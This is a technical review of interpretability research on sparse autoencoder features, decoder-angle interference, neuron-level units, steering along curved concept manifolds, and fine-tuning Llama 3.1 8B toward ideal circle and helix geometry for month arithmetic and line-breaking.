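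For each text in which a feature is active, they ran the rest of the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it. They then compared the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. With $\phi_c$ for the later layers working on text $c$, the effect of removing feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi_c(\hat{x} - f_j d_j) - \phi_c(\hat{x})$$

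Both runs start from the reconstruction, so the SAE's error doesn't count as an effect of the feature. The intervention adds $-f_j d_j$, which always has the same direction and varies only in length.

To see whether the change that comes out also keeps its direction, they took up to 64 texts per feature and averaged the cosine over all pairs of effects:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \cos\big(\Delta_j^{(a)}, \Delta_j^{(b)}\big)$$

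A feature scores 1 if it always pushes the output in the same direction. It scores close to 0 if its effects have nothing in common, but also if it pushes one way in half the texts and the opposite way in the other half. Hoang and colleagues therefore also tested for a shared axis, a few distinct directions, and effects confined to a small number of dimensions.

They expected the most consistent effects from features tied to stored facts, and picked out features that help the model link cities to countries:

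| SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Confined to a few dimensions | Diffuse | No pattern assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features had one consistent direction, and another 26 had a shared axis or several distinct directions. Removing a feature for France might raise the score of "Japan" in one sentence and of "Spanish" in another.

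Hoang and colleagues also studied features that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule from the prompt. Of 239 such features, counted once for each task and SAE, three had a consistent direction. One would not expect a feature that helps with copying to have one, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits. The features still affected the model's performance. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to sets of words, removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other equally active features left it at 93.6% on average.

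The exact counts depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose for their labels, and more than half of the city features fit none of the patterns. But those features also failed the test for a single direction, so consistent effects are rare whatever else those features might do. The experiment covers one layer of one small model and removes features at their natural strength. A large steering push could have more uniform effects.

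These results are consistent with the steering correlations. A refusal can begin with many different words, so a feature can reliably raise the refusal rate even though its effect on the logits varies from prompt to prompt.

Editing decoder angles directly controls only the first step of an intervention. Reducing the cosine between two features from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the overlap between the changes they make at layer 12 by exactly that much. The overlap between their effects on the output could be larger or smaller, and it could differ between texts. Hoang and colleagues compared each feature only with itself. A direct test would check whether pairs of features with larger decoder cosines also have more similar effects on the output.

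### What produces interference besides the angle

Decoder angles alone don't fully predict an intervention's effect, even before later layers process the result. Costa and Tolooshams derive their interference measure from the squared length of the reconstruction, so it also counts how often and how strongly two features are active together. If two perpendicular features have activations 3 and 4, their sum has squared length $9 + 16 = 25$. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the squared length is $25 + 2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 37$, and the extra 12 is the interference.

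Costa and Tolooshams call positive terms constructive and negative ones destructive, but these words describe only a term's effect on the length of the sum, and a constructive term can make the reconstruction worse. In their SAEs with separate encoder and decoder vectors, trained on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, the two kinds together amounted to roughly 40% to 50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, so training clearly did not push them toward zero.

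What training did do was separate the pairs that are active together. The squared cosines across the whole dictionary grew as training went on, while the squared interference fell from its peak. Costa and Tolooshams explain this using an SAE in which each feature has a single vector for detecting and writing. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active, with cosine $\rho$, a small training step of size $\eta$ lowers their squared cosine by about

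$$4\eta\rho^2\,\|f_i d_i - f_j d_j\|^2$$

With activations of 3 and 4, a cosine of 0.5 and a step of 0.001, the squared cosine falls from 0.25 to about 0.237. Two features that are never active together are not pushed apart in this way. The formula covers only two active features and one example at a time, but the same tendency appeared in full training runs. A penalty that treats all pairs alike therefore applies much of its pressure to pairs that reconstruction does not push apart.

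The SAE can also leave an angle as it is and compensate elsewhere. In a version where a single vector still does both jobs but each feature has a bias, the theory predicts that the bias will cancel the average contamination from the feature's neighbours:

$$b_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid f_i > 0]$$

Suppose feature $i$ has a cosine of 0.2 with one neighbour, and the neighbour's activation averages 5 when $i$ is active. The neighbour then adds an average of 1 to the reading for $i$, which a bias of −1 cancels. The SAEs' learned biases were close to the predicted ones, especially for TopK and BatchTopK. Shrinking the encoder vector has a similar effect. If the activation of $i$ averages 4, the predicted scale is $1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8$.

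Turning feature $i$ at right angles to that neighbour in a finished dictionary, while keeping the old bias, removes the interference but makes the feature less accurate. On an activation where $i$ is present at 4 and the neighbour at 5, the reading before the edit is $4 + 1 - 1 = 4$. After the edit, the neighbour contributes nothing, $i$ contributes about 2% less, and the reading is $3.92 - 1 = 2.92$. The encoder and bias therefore have to be retrained along with the decoder.

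The angle may still matter, because steering changes how often features are active together, which Costa and Tolooshams measure on ordinary text. The earlier pair with a cosine of 0.6 fires together once in a thousand tokens and scores 0.0024. Suppose the second feature is active on one token in a hundred. If someone holds the first feature on throughout, the two are active together on all of those tokens, and the score rises tenfold to 0.024, assuming the average product of their activations stays the same. Overlap that is harmless in normal use can thus become a side effect of an intervention. Costa and Tolooshams didn't intervene on a model and make no claims about model behaviour, so this remains to be tested.

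### Neurons and SAE features as units

All of these angles are between SAE features, and they matter less if the model doesn't work with those features. The obvious alternative is that it works with its neurons, the hidden units in its feed-forward (MLP) blocks. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Neurons therefore have output directions too, and the model's weights fix the angles between them.

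Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first circulated in 2024) compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret on average. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme challenged this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier work misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

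Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert blocks on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so the contexts that activate it seem unrelated even though its output is the same name each time. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part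 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Those neurons are spread over all the layers, so their number isn't directly comparable with the few dozen features that an SAE keeps at one layer, but there are still a great many to follow, however readable each one is.

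*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides the most useful evidence about SAE geometry, in an appendix that compares two SAEs with 262,144 features each, trained on the output of one MLP block in Gemma 3 4B from different random seeds. Only 4.39% of the features closely matched a single neuron. Of those, 83.4% reappeared in the other SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest, so about three quarters of the features that reappeared were near-copies of neurons. The angle between two such copies approximates an angle in the model's own weights, and a penalty that widens it makes the dictionary less faithful. For most other pairs, the particular angle may not survive retraining the SAE, even if the subspace does, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. Changing one of these angles loses less, but is also less likely to reveal anything about the model.

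Those two SAEs take the output of a single MLP block as input, where neurons are the natural comparison. The SAEs that Khan, Hoang and their colleagues used take the residual stream as input, which sums the outputs of all earlier layers and has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression by superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because overlap in every part of the network would create too much noise. If that is right, a model can have readable neurons and still need overlapping directions in the residual stream.

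## Moving several features together along a curved structure

Steering along one decoder direction suits concepts that vary along a straight line, but many concepts don't. A language model's activations for the days of the week lie on a loop, and its activations for calendar years lie on a helix. An SAE typically covers such a curve, or concept manifold, with many features that each respond to one part of it. To move an activation along the curve, an editor has to lower some of these features and raise others.

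Two studies from 2026 tried such coordinated edits. One moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations along fitted curves, without using an SAE, and got more natural intermediate outputs than it did with straight lines. The other rotated pairs of SAE features in a network that simulates fluid flow. Both edited activations during a run without changing any weights, so the effects ended with the run. Reshaping the curve itself takes training, as when researchers fine-tune Llama toward a circle or helix.

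### How SAE features cover a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, one small group of features $S$ rebuilds every point:

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i\Big\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the curve}$$

The group has at most one feature for each dimension of the flat space containing the curve. A circle lies in a plane, so its group has two features. The same features represent every point on the curve, and only their strengths change from point to point.

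In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and moving along the curve switches one feature off and the next one on. In dilution, several features are active at each point, and neighbouring points share most of them, so the active set changes gradually. Dilution uses far more features in total than compact capture would need.

A full circle around zero needs at least three SAE features, not two. SAE activations can't be negative, so two feature directions can reach only the wedge between them.

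The researchers trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. For each concept, they added features to a group one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The explained variation kept rising well after the group had more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had features for the decade and features for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler example, in which a feature for cold weather activates at one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat activates at the other.

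SAE training can favour covering a curve with many features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more features each covered a narrower arc. In an even ring of 24 features, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine of 0.97, so a penalty on overlap would be large for neighbouring pairs.

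Covering a common curve so finely can also leave too few features for rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts because most of the other features went to a single curve. But when points around a circle also varied in their distance from its centre, the trained SAEs stopped dividing the circle into ever finer arcs. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real models.

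Decoder angles are a poor guide to which features belong to the same curve. Features that capture a curve compactly may be nearly perpendicular, and features that cover different stretches of it may point in quite different directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested this with the three best features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to sort the nine features into their groups. Measures of which features are active together did much better, including an Ising model. It fits a coupling $J_{ij}$ to each pair, which makes the odds that feature $i$ is active depend on the state of every other feature:

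$$\log\frac{P(i\ \text{active})}{P(i\ \text{inactive})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. A positive coupling means that two features tend to be active together after controlling for all the other features. Compact capture produces positive couplings, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture.

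Anyone who uses only the cosine matrix to pick a group of features to edit may miss part of the curve. However, the test covered only nine features, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekday and month circles by grouping features by cosine similarity.

### A push, a straight line and a rotation

Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 1 in the plane of two perpendicular features. An activation starts at $(1, 0)$, and the target is a quarter turn away at $(0, 1)$.

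Raising the second feature by 1 gives $(1, 1)$. The angle is 45°, but the activation has length 1.41 and lies well outside the circle. Raising it by 3 instead gives $(1, 3)$, with an angle of 72° and a length of 3.16. Raising the second feature alone never brings the angle to 90°, because the first feature is still active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that leaving the curve is one reason steering with single features is often brittle, but doesn't test this.

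A straight line from start to target lowers the first feature while raising the second. It reaches the target but cuts through the inside of the circle. On a unit circle, if the two points are an angle $\theta$ apart, the line's midpoint is $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. For neighbouring days on an evenly spaced weekday circle, this distance is 0.90, so the midpoint is close to the curve. For Monday and Thursday, it is only 0.22. The angle also changes unevenly along the line. The middle fifth of the line from Monday to Thursday covers 82° of the 154° between them, so the path passes Tuesday and Wednesday quickly and well inside the circle.

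A rotation by $\theta$ changes both activations together:

$$a' = a\cos\theta - b\sin\theta, \qquad b' = a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta$$

Squaring and adding gives $a'^2 + b'^2 = a^2 + b^2$, so the radius stays the same. A rotation of 45° takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is on the circle. These edits change where one activation is relative to the others, while leaving every decoder direction unchanged.

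### Steering Llama along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activations at layer 28, near the end of the model, and reduced them to 64 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Then they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

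If $s(u)$ is the activation at position $u$ on the curve, the two paths between activations $h_0$ and $h_1$ are

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. At 50 points along each path, they put the activation into the model and recorded its next-token probabilities, averaged over 16 prompts.

Moving along the curve shifted probability from each day to the next in order, while moving along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the concept received more total probability than any single answer.

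To score these side effects, they fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without steering. They measured the distance from each steered output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on that curve as $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, which is zero when the two match, and added it up over the 50 points:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
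| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Moving along a straight line did 2.6 to 3.0 times worse than moving along the curve, but the absolute damage varied much more between concepts than this ratio did. The overlap between two distributions, $\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, is 1 when they are identical. For weekdays, the typical overlap was about 0.98 on the straight line and 0.99 on the curve. For ages, it was 0.76 and 0.90.

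Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. For the weekday and letter tasks, those components should have captured all the variation, because the tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, and 49 activations can vary in at most 48 dimensions. Straight-line steering did about as badly on those two tasks as on months and ages, so the difference in what was replaced probably doesn't explain its poor results.

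The choice of score matters more, because the curve is fitted through the average activations for the days in between, and the score judges naturalness against the model's normal outputs for those same days. Someone who only wants to turn Monday into Friday may not care about them, and the curved and straight paths end at essentially the same average activation. The curve's advantage is at partial strengths, where it gives an intermediate answer instead of a muddled one.

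Working in the opposite direction, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and bent the path toward the fitted curve. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the resulting path scored 0.75 for months, compared with 0.32 for a straight line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24.

Straight-line distances between activations can also be misleading. For activations representing ages, these distances correlated at only 0.36 with distances along the curve of outputs, while distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.999. A matrix of only straight-line distances would not show this closer relationship.

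The experiment closest to the problem of interference used a 5 × 5 grid with an arbitrary word in each cell. The model learned which words are neighbours from a long random walk through the grid, and the researchers fitted a curved sheet to its activations. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed the model's vertical position on the grid and left its horizontal position almost unchanged, while steering along the other axis did the reverse. Straight-line steering jumped between the end points. The plots show this clearly, but the study gives no score for the off-target movement.

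All these tests concern the next token and simple concepts whose order is known in advance. They don't measure side effects on fluency, knowledge or performance on unrelated tasks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that side effects generally grew as steering made the model express the target concept more strongly. No activation-steering method in the comparison had a clearly better trade-off between the two than prompting. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for labelled answers by learning the curve from the activations, but it uses the same naturalness score as Wurgaft and colleagues.

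### Rotating pairs of SAE features in a fluid simulator

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, edited SAE features in a neural network that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder, much faster than a full simulation. The flow sheds vortices in a regular cycle, and the network's predictions can drift out of step, with the right vortices at the wrong times. To test a correction, the researchers shifted the network's own prediction by eight frames (about a third of a cycle) and edited activations to try to reproduce the shifted version.

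The network represents each mesh point with 128 numbers, which the SAE turns into 1,024 features. Hu and colleagues averaged each feature over the mesh at every time step, which gave one wave per feature. They used a Hilbert transform to find each wave's phase, its position in the cycle. Then they looked for pairs of strong waves with nearly the same frequency and phases about 90° apart.

Such a pair behaves like a cosine and a sine. If the activations are $\cos\omega t$ and $\sin\omega t$, rotating them by an angle $\varphi$ gives

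$$\cos(\omega t + \varphi), \qquad \sin(\omega t + \varphi)$$

which is the same oscillation at a different point in its cycle. A shift of a third of a cycle corresponds to a rotation of 120°.

Each feature has a value at every mesh point, so the researchers subtracted its average over time and compressed the rest into eight spatial patterns whose strengths vary over time. They paired the two features' patterns in order, first with first and second with second, and rotated the strengths within each pair. Each pair's rotation angle was a straight line in time plus six slow cosine waves, which takes eight numbers to describe. They fitted these numbers to the target for between four and eight pairs, keeping the network and the SAE frozen.

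They applied the same procedure to principal components and to the raw activations, and also tried three constant edits to ten individual SAE features:

| Edit | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the wake | Error relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate SAE features | 26.1% | 35.0% | 0.993 |
| Rotate principal components | 16.0% | 21.0% | 1.058 |
| Rotate raw activations | 4.1% | 7.5% | 1.131 |
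| Add a constant to SAE features | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.154 |
| Scale SAE features | −118.6% | −81.4% | 1.707 |
| Clamp SAE features | −494.1% | −149.6% | 2.814 |

The errors are for horizontal velocity, and the last column divides the typical error by the typical size of the target, so a prediction of zero everywhere would score 1. The original prediction scored 1.154, as did the edit with no effect, so all three rotations improved on it. Hu and colleagues count only the SAE rotation as an improvement, because they look for a score below 1 rather than below 1.154. Even the best rotation left about three quarters of the squared error.

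All 15 SAE configurations reduced the error more than the best configuration for principal components did, and the worst of them reduced it by 21.3%. Hu and colleagues credit the SAE's sparsity, which separates the vortices from other parts of the flow. Having more pairs to choose from may also have helped, since the 1,024 SAE features form about 524,000 pairs and the 128 principal components form only 8,128. The researchers tested only one simulated flow and one shift, and they used the same flow to choose the best configurations and to compute the final scores.

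The rotation can distort the oscillation. It preserves the amplitude if the pair traces a circle, but the example that Hu and colleagues plot traces an ellipse. On an ellipse that reaches 2 along one axis and 1 along the other, a quarter turn takes $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, which is twice the curve's reach in that direction. The procedure also does not prevent rotated activations from becoming negative, and this SAE's encoder cannot produce negative activations.

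Clamping multiplied the squared error in velocity by almost six, and scaling more than doubled it, with damage across much of the flow. The rotations mostly changed the wake, where the vortices are. There, rotating principal components made the velocity less accurate at more points than rotating SAE features did. Hu and colleagues report no check on pressure or on whether the edited flow still conserves mass, so an edit that improves the match in velocity could still make the flow less physical.

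The failure of the single-feature edits is weaker evidence for coordination than it appears from the table. Clamping replaces a wave with a constant value, so it was unlikely to work. Scaling by 1 changes nothing and would score 0%, so the fitted scale's score of −118.6% suggests a problem with the fitting as much as with scaling. The rotations could also vary over time, while the other edits were constant. A fairer comparison would adjust each feature separately over time, with as many fitted parameters as the rotation has.

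The method for choosing pairs depends on a steady oscillation, which ordinary text doesn't provide. In a language model, an editor would have to look at which features activate together to find the ones that cover a curve, then change them jointly to move along it. Wurgaft and colleagues' results suggest that following the curve would give cleaner intermediate answers than moving in a straight line, but the researchers didn't compare it with pushing a single SAE feature.

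## Training Llama toward an ideal circle and helix

Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along a curve, but in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues reshaped the curve itself by changing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Their training loss depended only on the positions of the model's internal representations, not on its answers. The model still got much better at adding months, and its average error in breaking lines of text fell by almost half. But copying the corrected positions into the original model hardly improved it, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the representations that the loss targeted.

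They read the positions with linear probes trained on labelled examples and used no SAE. The edit changes distances between activations, and it is relevant to SAE features only where those features cover the same curves.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding ordinary numbers, not by moving halfway around the circle that its activations for the twelve months form. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts 14 to February. The researchers took the part of the activation that holds the sum in months questions and copied it into plain addition prompts. Llama then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never output a month.

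Llama stores these numbers on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle of period $T$, the number $v$ sits at an angle of $360° \times v/T$, so the circle of period 10 captures the last digit and the circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. None of these periods is 12, so training the numbers toward a twelve-month circle would have imposed a shape that Llama doesn't use for the addition.

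Llama answers correctly whenever the sum is 12 or less, but it scores only 36.3% on the full set of 1,074 questions, whose sums go up to 96. The errors don't always come from the addition. On questions about months that Llama got wrong, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum in 63% of their patches. When asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, the model could compute 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

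### The two parts of the loss

Todd and colleagues trained their probes on plain sums such as "8+5=" and applied them at layer 18, where the addition takes place. Each pair of probes gives a number's coordinates in the plane of one circle. The loss covered eight planes, four for the starting month and four for the offset (the number of months to add), with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, but included no target for the sum.

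For each plane, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\frac{\|\hat{\mu}_v - \mu_v\|^2}{r_0^2} \;+\; \lambda\Big(\frac{s}{s_0} - \tau\Big)^2$$

where $V$ is the number of values. In the first term, $\hat{\mu}_v$ is the average position of all questions with the value $v$, and $\mu_v$ is the target for that average. Dividing by $r_0$, the typical distance of the original averages from their centre, puts large and small circles on the same scale. The second term controls scatter. The typical distance of a question from the average for its value is $s$ now and was $s_0$ in the original model, and the term is smallest when their ratio equals $\tau$.

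To find the target for the value 3 on a circle of period 5, start with the angle, which is $360° \times 3/5 = 216°$. On a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, that gives

$$u_3 = (\cos 216°, \sin 216°) = (-0.81, -0.59)$$

The value 8 has the same target, because adding 5 goes once around the circle.

The model's own circle has a different centre, size and orientation. Before training, Todd and colleagues therefore found the rotation or reflection $Q$ that best fits the ideal points to the existing averages, and set

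$$\mu_v = c + \alpha\, r_0\, Q\, u_v$$

where $c$ is the existing centre and $\alpha$ sets the size. Suppose the centre is $(2, 1)$, $r_0$ is 2, and $Q$ is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes $u_3$ to $(0.59, -0.81)$. With the $\alpha$ of 1.45 that they used for months, the target is about $(3.70, -1.35)$. The alignment keeps the training from wasting effort on turning a circle that the later layers already read correctly. It also ties the method to one fixed shape, whereas the loss in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) constrains a layout without prescribing exact positions.

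They set $\tau$ to 1.25, so the questions for each value could scatter 25% more widely than before. Because the circle was meant to grow by 45%, even this wider scatter would be about 14% smaller relative to the circle.

Removing the scatter altogether does harm. In one variant, the loss pulled every question to its target instead of pulling only the averages. For $N$ questions at positions $x$ with the same value, the average squared distance from the target splits into two parts:

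$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \|x-\mu\|^2 = \|\hat{\mu}-\mu\|^2 + s^2$$

The loss therefore keeps falling until all questions with the same value land on a single point. Without the second term to prevent this, accuracy reached only 45.0%. Even on the training sums, accuracy was 65.4%, below the original model's 79.0%. With the second term, the same variant scored up to 69.6%. Some of the apparent noise around the ideal circle evidently carries information that the model needs.

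A LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, changed only layer 4 and added about 55,000 weights. Training ran for 200 steps on the 210 questions with sums up to 24.

### Accuracy beyond the training range

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct months, using the same 210 questions, gives a standard of comparison:

| Training | All sums | Sums 2–24 (trained) | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
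| None | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Geometry, rank-1 LoRA | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| Answers, best LoRA (rank 8) | 71.9% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Answers, rank-1 LoRA in the same layer | 54.3% | 100.0% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
| Answers, all weights | 63.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 42.2% |

Every method loses accuracy outside the range it trained on. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy keeps falling as the sums grow, and the rank-1 version ends up barely more accurate than the original model. With geometric supervision, accuracy drops by about 30 points just outside the training range and then levels off. This may be because cleaner circles help with any number, while training on answers partly teaches the model which month goes with each sum it saw in training.

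The advantage of 73.3% over 71.9% means little, because the geometry result had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across three random seeds, and both figures come from the settings that did best on the questions used for the final score. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8% overall, with standard deviations of 1.8 points for geometry and 6.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On sums from 37 to 96, which were not used for training or for choosing the settings, geometry scored 45.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 44.7%. The original model scored 25.6% on these sums, so both methods did improve it, but it still got more than half of them wrong.

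Geometric supervision does better than training on answers when both must use the same layer and rank. Over 85 such pairs, geometric supervision averaged 47.3% on sums from 37 to 96, compared with 35.8% for training on answers.

### A helix for counting characters

The second task is to break text into lines of a fixed width, which the model has to work out from earlier lines. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, showed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the characters since the last line break along a twisted curve. Todd and colleagues found a similar curve at layer 5 of Llama and trained it toward an ideal helix. For a count of $v$ characters, the ideal position is

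$$u_v = \big(\cos(2\pi v/155),\; \sin(2\pi v/155),\; v/155\big)$$

before alignment. The curve makes one turn in 155 characters while its third coordinate rises steadily. Here they aimed to halve the scatter around each average. The LoRA changed the first six layers and trained on widths from 20 to 150 characters, while the tests went up to 300.

This curve is directly linked to SAE features. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) examined an SAE for the same layer of the same model. The 20 features that varied most with position peaked at different counts across almost the whole range from 0 to 149. The space spanned by the selected features contained nearly all of the curve. Moving the curve should therefore change how strongly many of these features activate.

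The effect on the angles between features is harder to predict. An SAE trained on the original model keeps the same decoder directions when the model's weights change, and Todd and colleagues did not train a new SAE. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features covering the curve in the dictionary of a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that spans several layers). Neighbouring features had positive cosines, features further apart had negative ones, and those further apart still had positive ones again. They show in a toy model that this pattern arises when the points on a curve must stay distinguishable in only a few dimensions. If the same holds in Llama, forcing the curve into a smooth helix would change many cosines at once, including those between features at distant counts.

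Geometric supervision cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 4.6. The standard deviation across three seeds was 0.1 for both, so ordinary fine-tuning was clearly better here. The gap was widest when the model had seen few earlier lines, and was about 0.4 characters when it had seen five or more.

The average improved after geometric supervision, but the model broke lines too early slightly more often than the original did. These early breaks were off by fewer characters. The original's average was high partly because it sometimes broke a line 40 to 100 characters too soon.

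A neater helix does not guarantee better line breaks. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the original model's readings, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 93% after geometric supervision, but the model with ordinary fine-tuning made smaller errors than the one with geometric supervision. For counts from 20 to 300, the fit after geometric supervision was only 34%, because the curve did not make a second turn beyond the trained range.

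### How much the shape contributes

To separate the effect of the ideal shape from that of simply training on the right quantities, Todd and colleagues tried other targets:

| Target | Months, accuracy | Line breaks, average error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original layout, enlarged | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
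| The number itself, from a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

Enlarging the original layout without changing its shape moves the averages further apart, and this alone produced about 70% of the gain on both tasks. Correcting the shape added 11 points on months and 1.7 characters on line breaks, but much of the benefit comes from making different values easier to tell apart.

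On the months task, training toward circles built in random directions left the model worse than it started. When the researchers kept the right planes but shuffled which value went where, accuracy fell to 10.2%, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve months. On line breaks, however, random directions still gave almost half of the full improvement. Perhaps training toward any target that depends on the count leads the early layers to track it more accurately.

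Adding more circles helped only up to a point. Training only the period-2 planes, which separate odd numbers from even ones, already gave about 63%. Four periods gave the best result, and with more than six the model did worse than with period 2 alone. By then, most of the added periods were ones Llama hardly uses for addition. Anyone choosing a target for a geometry edit would need to know which parts of the layout the model relies on, and learning that took several earlier studies even for the months of the year.

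### Patching shows where the improvement lies

If cleaner circles directly caused the better answers, copying them into the original model should improve it. Todd and colleagues ran both models on each question and replaced the original model's activation at layer 18 with the fine-tuned model's, but only within the eight supervised planes. The original model's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%. Doing the same with an equally large random set of directions had the same negligible effect.

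They then subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's for every question and computed the directions in which the two differed most. Patching the single most changed direction raised accuracy to 49.2%. Patching the top 16, in an activation with 4,096 dimensions, raised it to 68.9%, which is 88% of the gain. Patching 16 random directions gave 36.5%.

Those 16 directions mainly encode the sum. When the researchers replaced each question's position in them with the average for all questions with the same sum, the original model still reached 60.5% accuracy. When they used the average for questions with the same offset, accuracy fell to 22.2%. Yet the offset explained 64% of the variance in the change between the two models, while the sum explained 44%, so the largest part of a change isn't necessarily the part that affects the answer.

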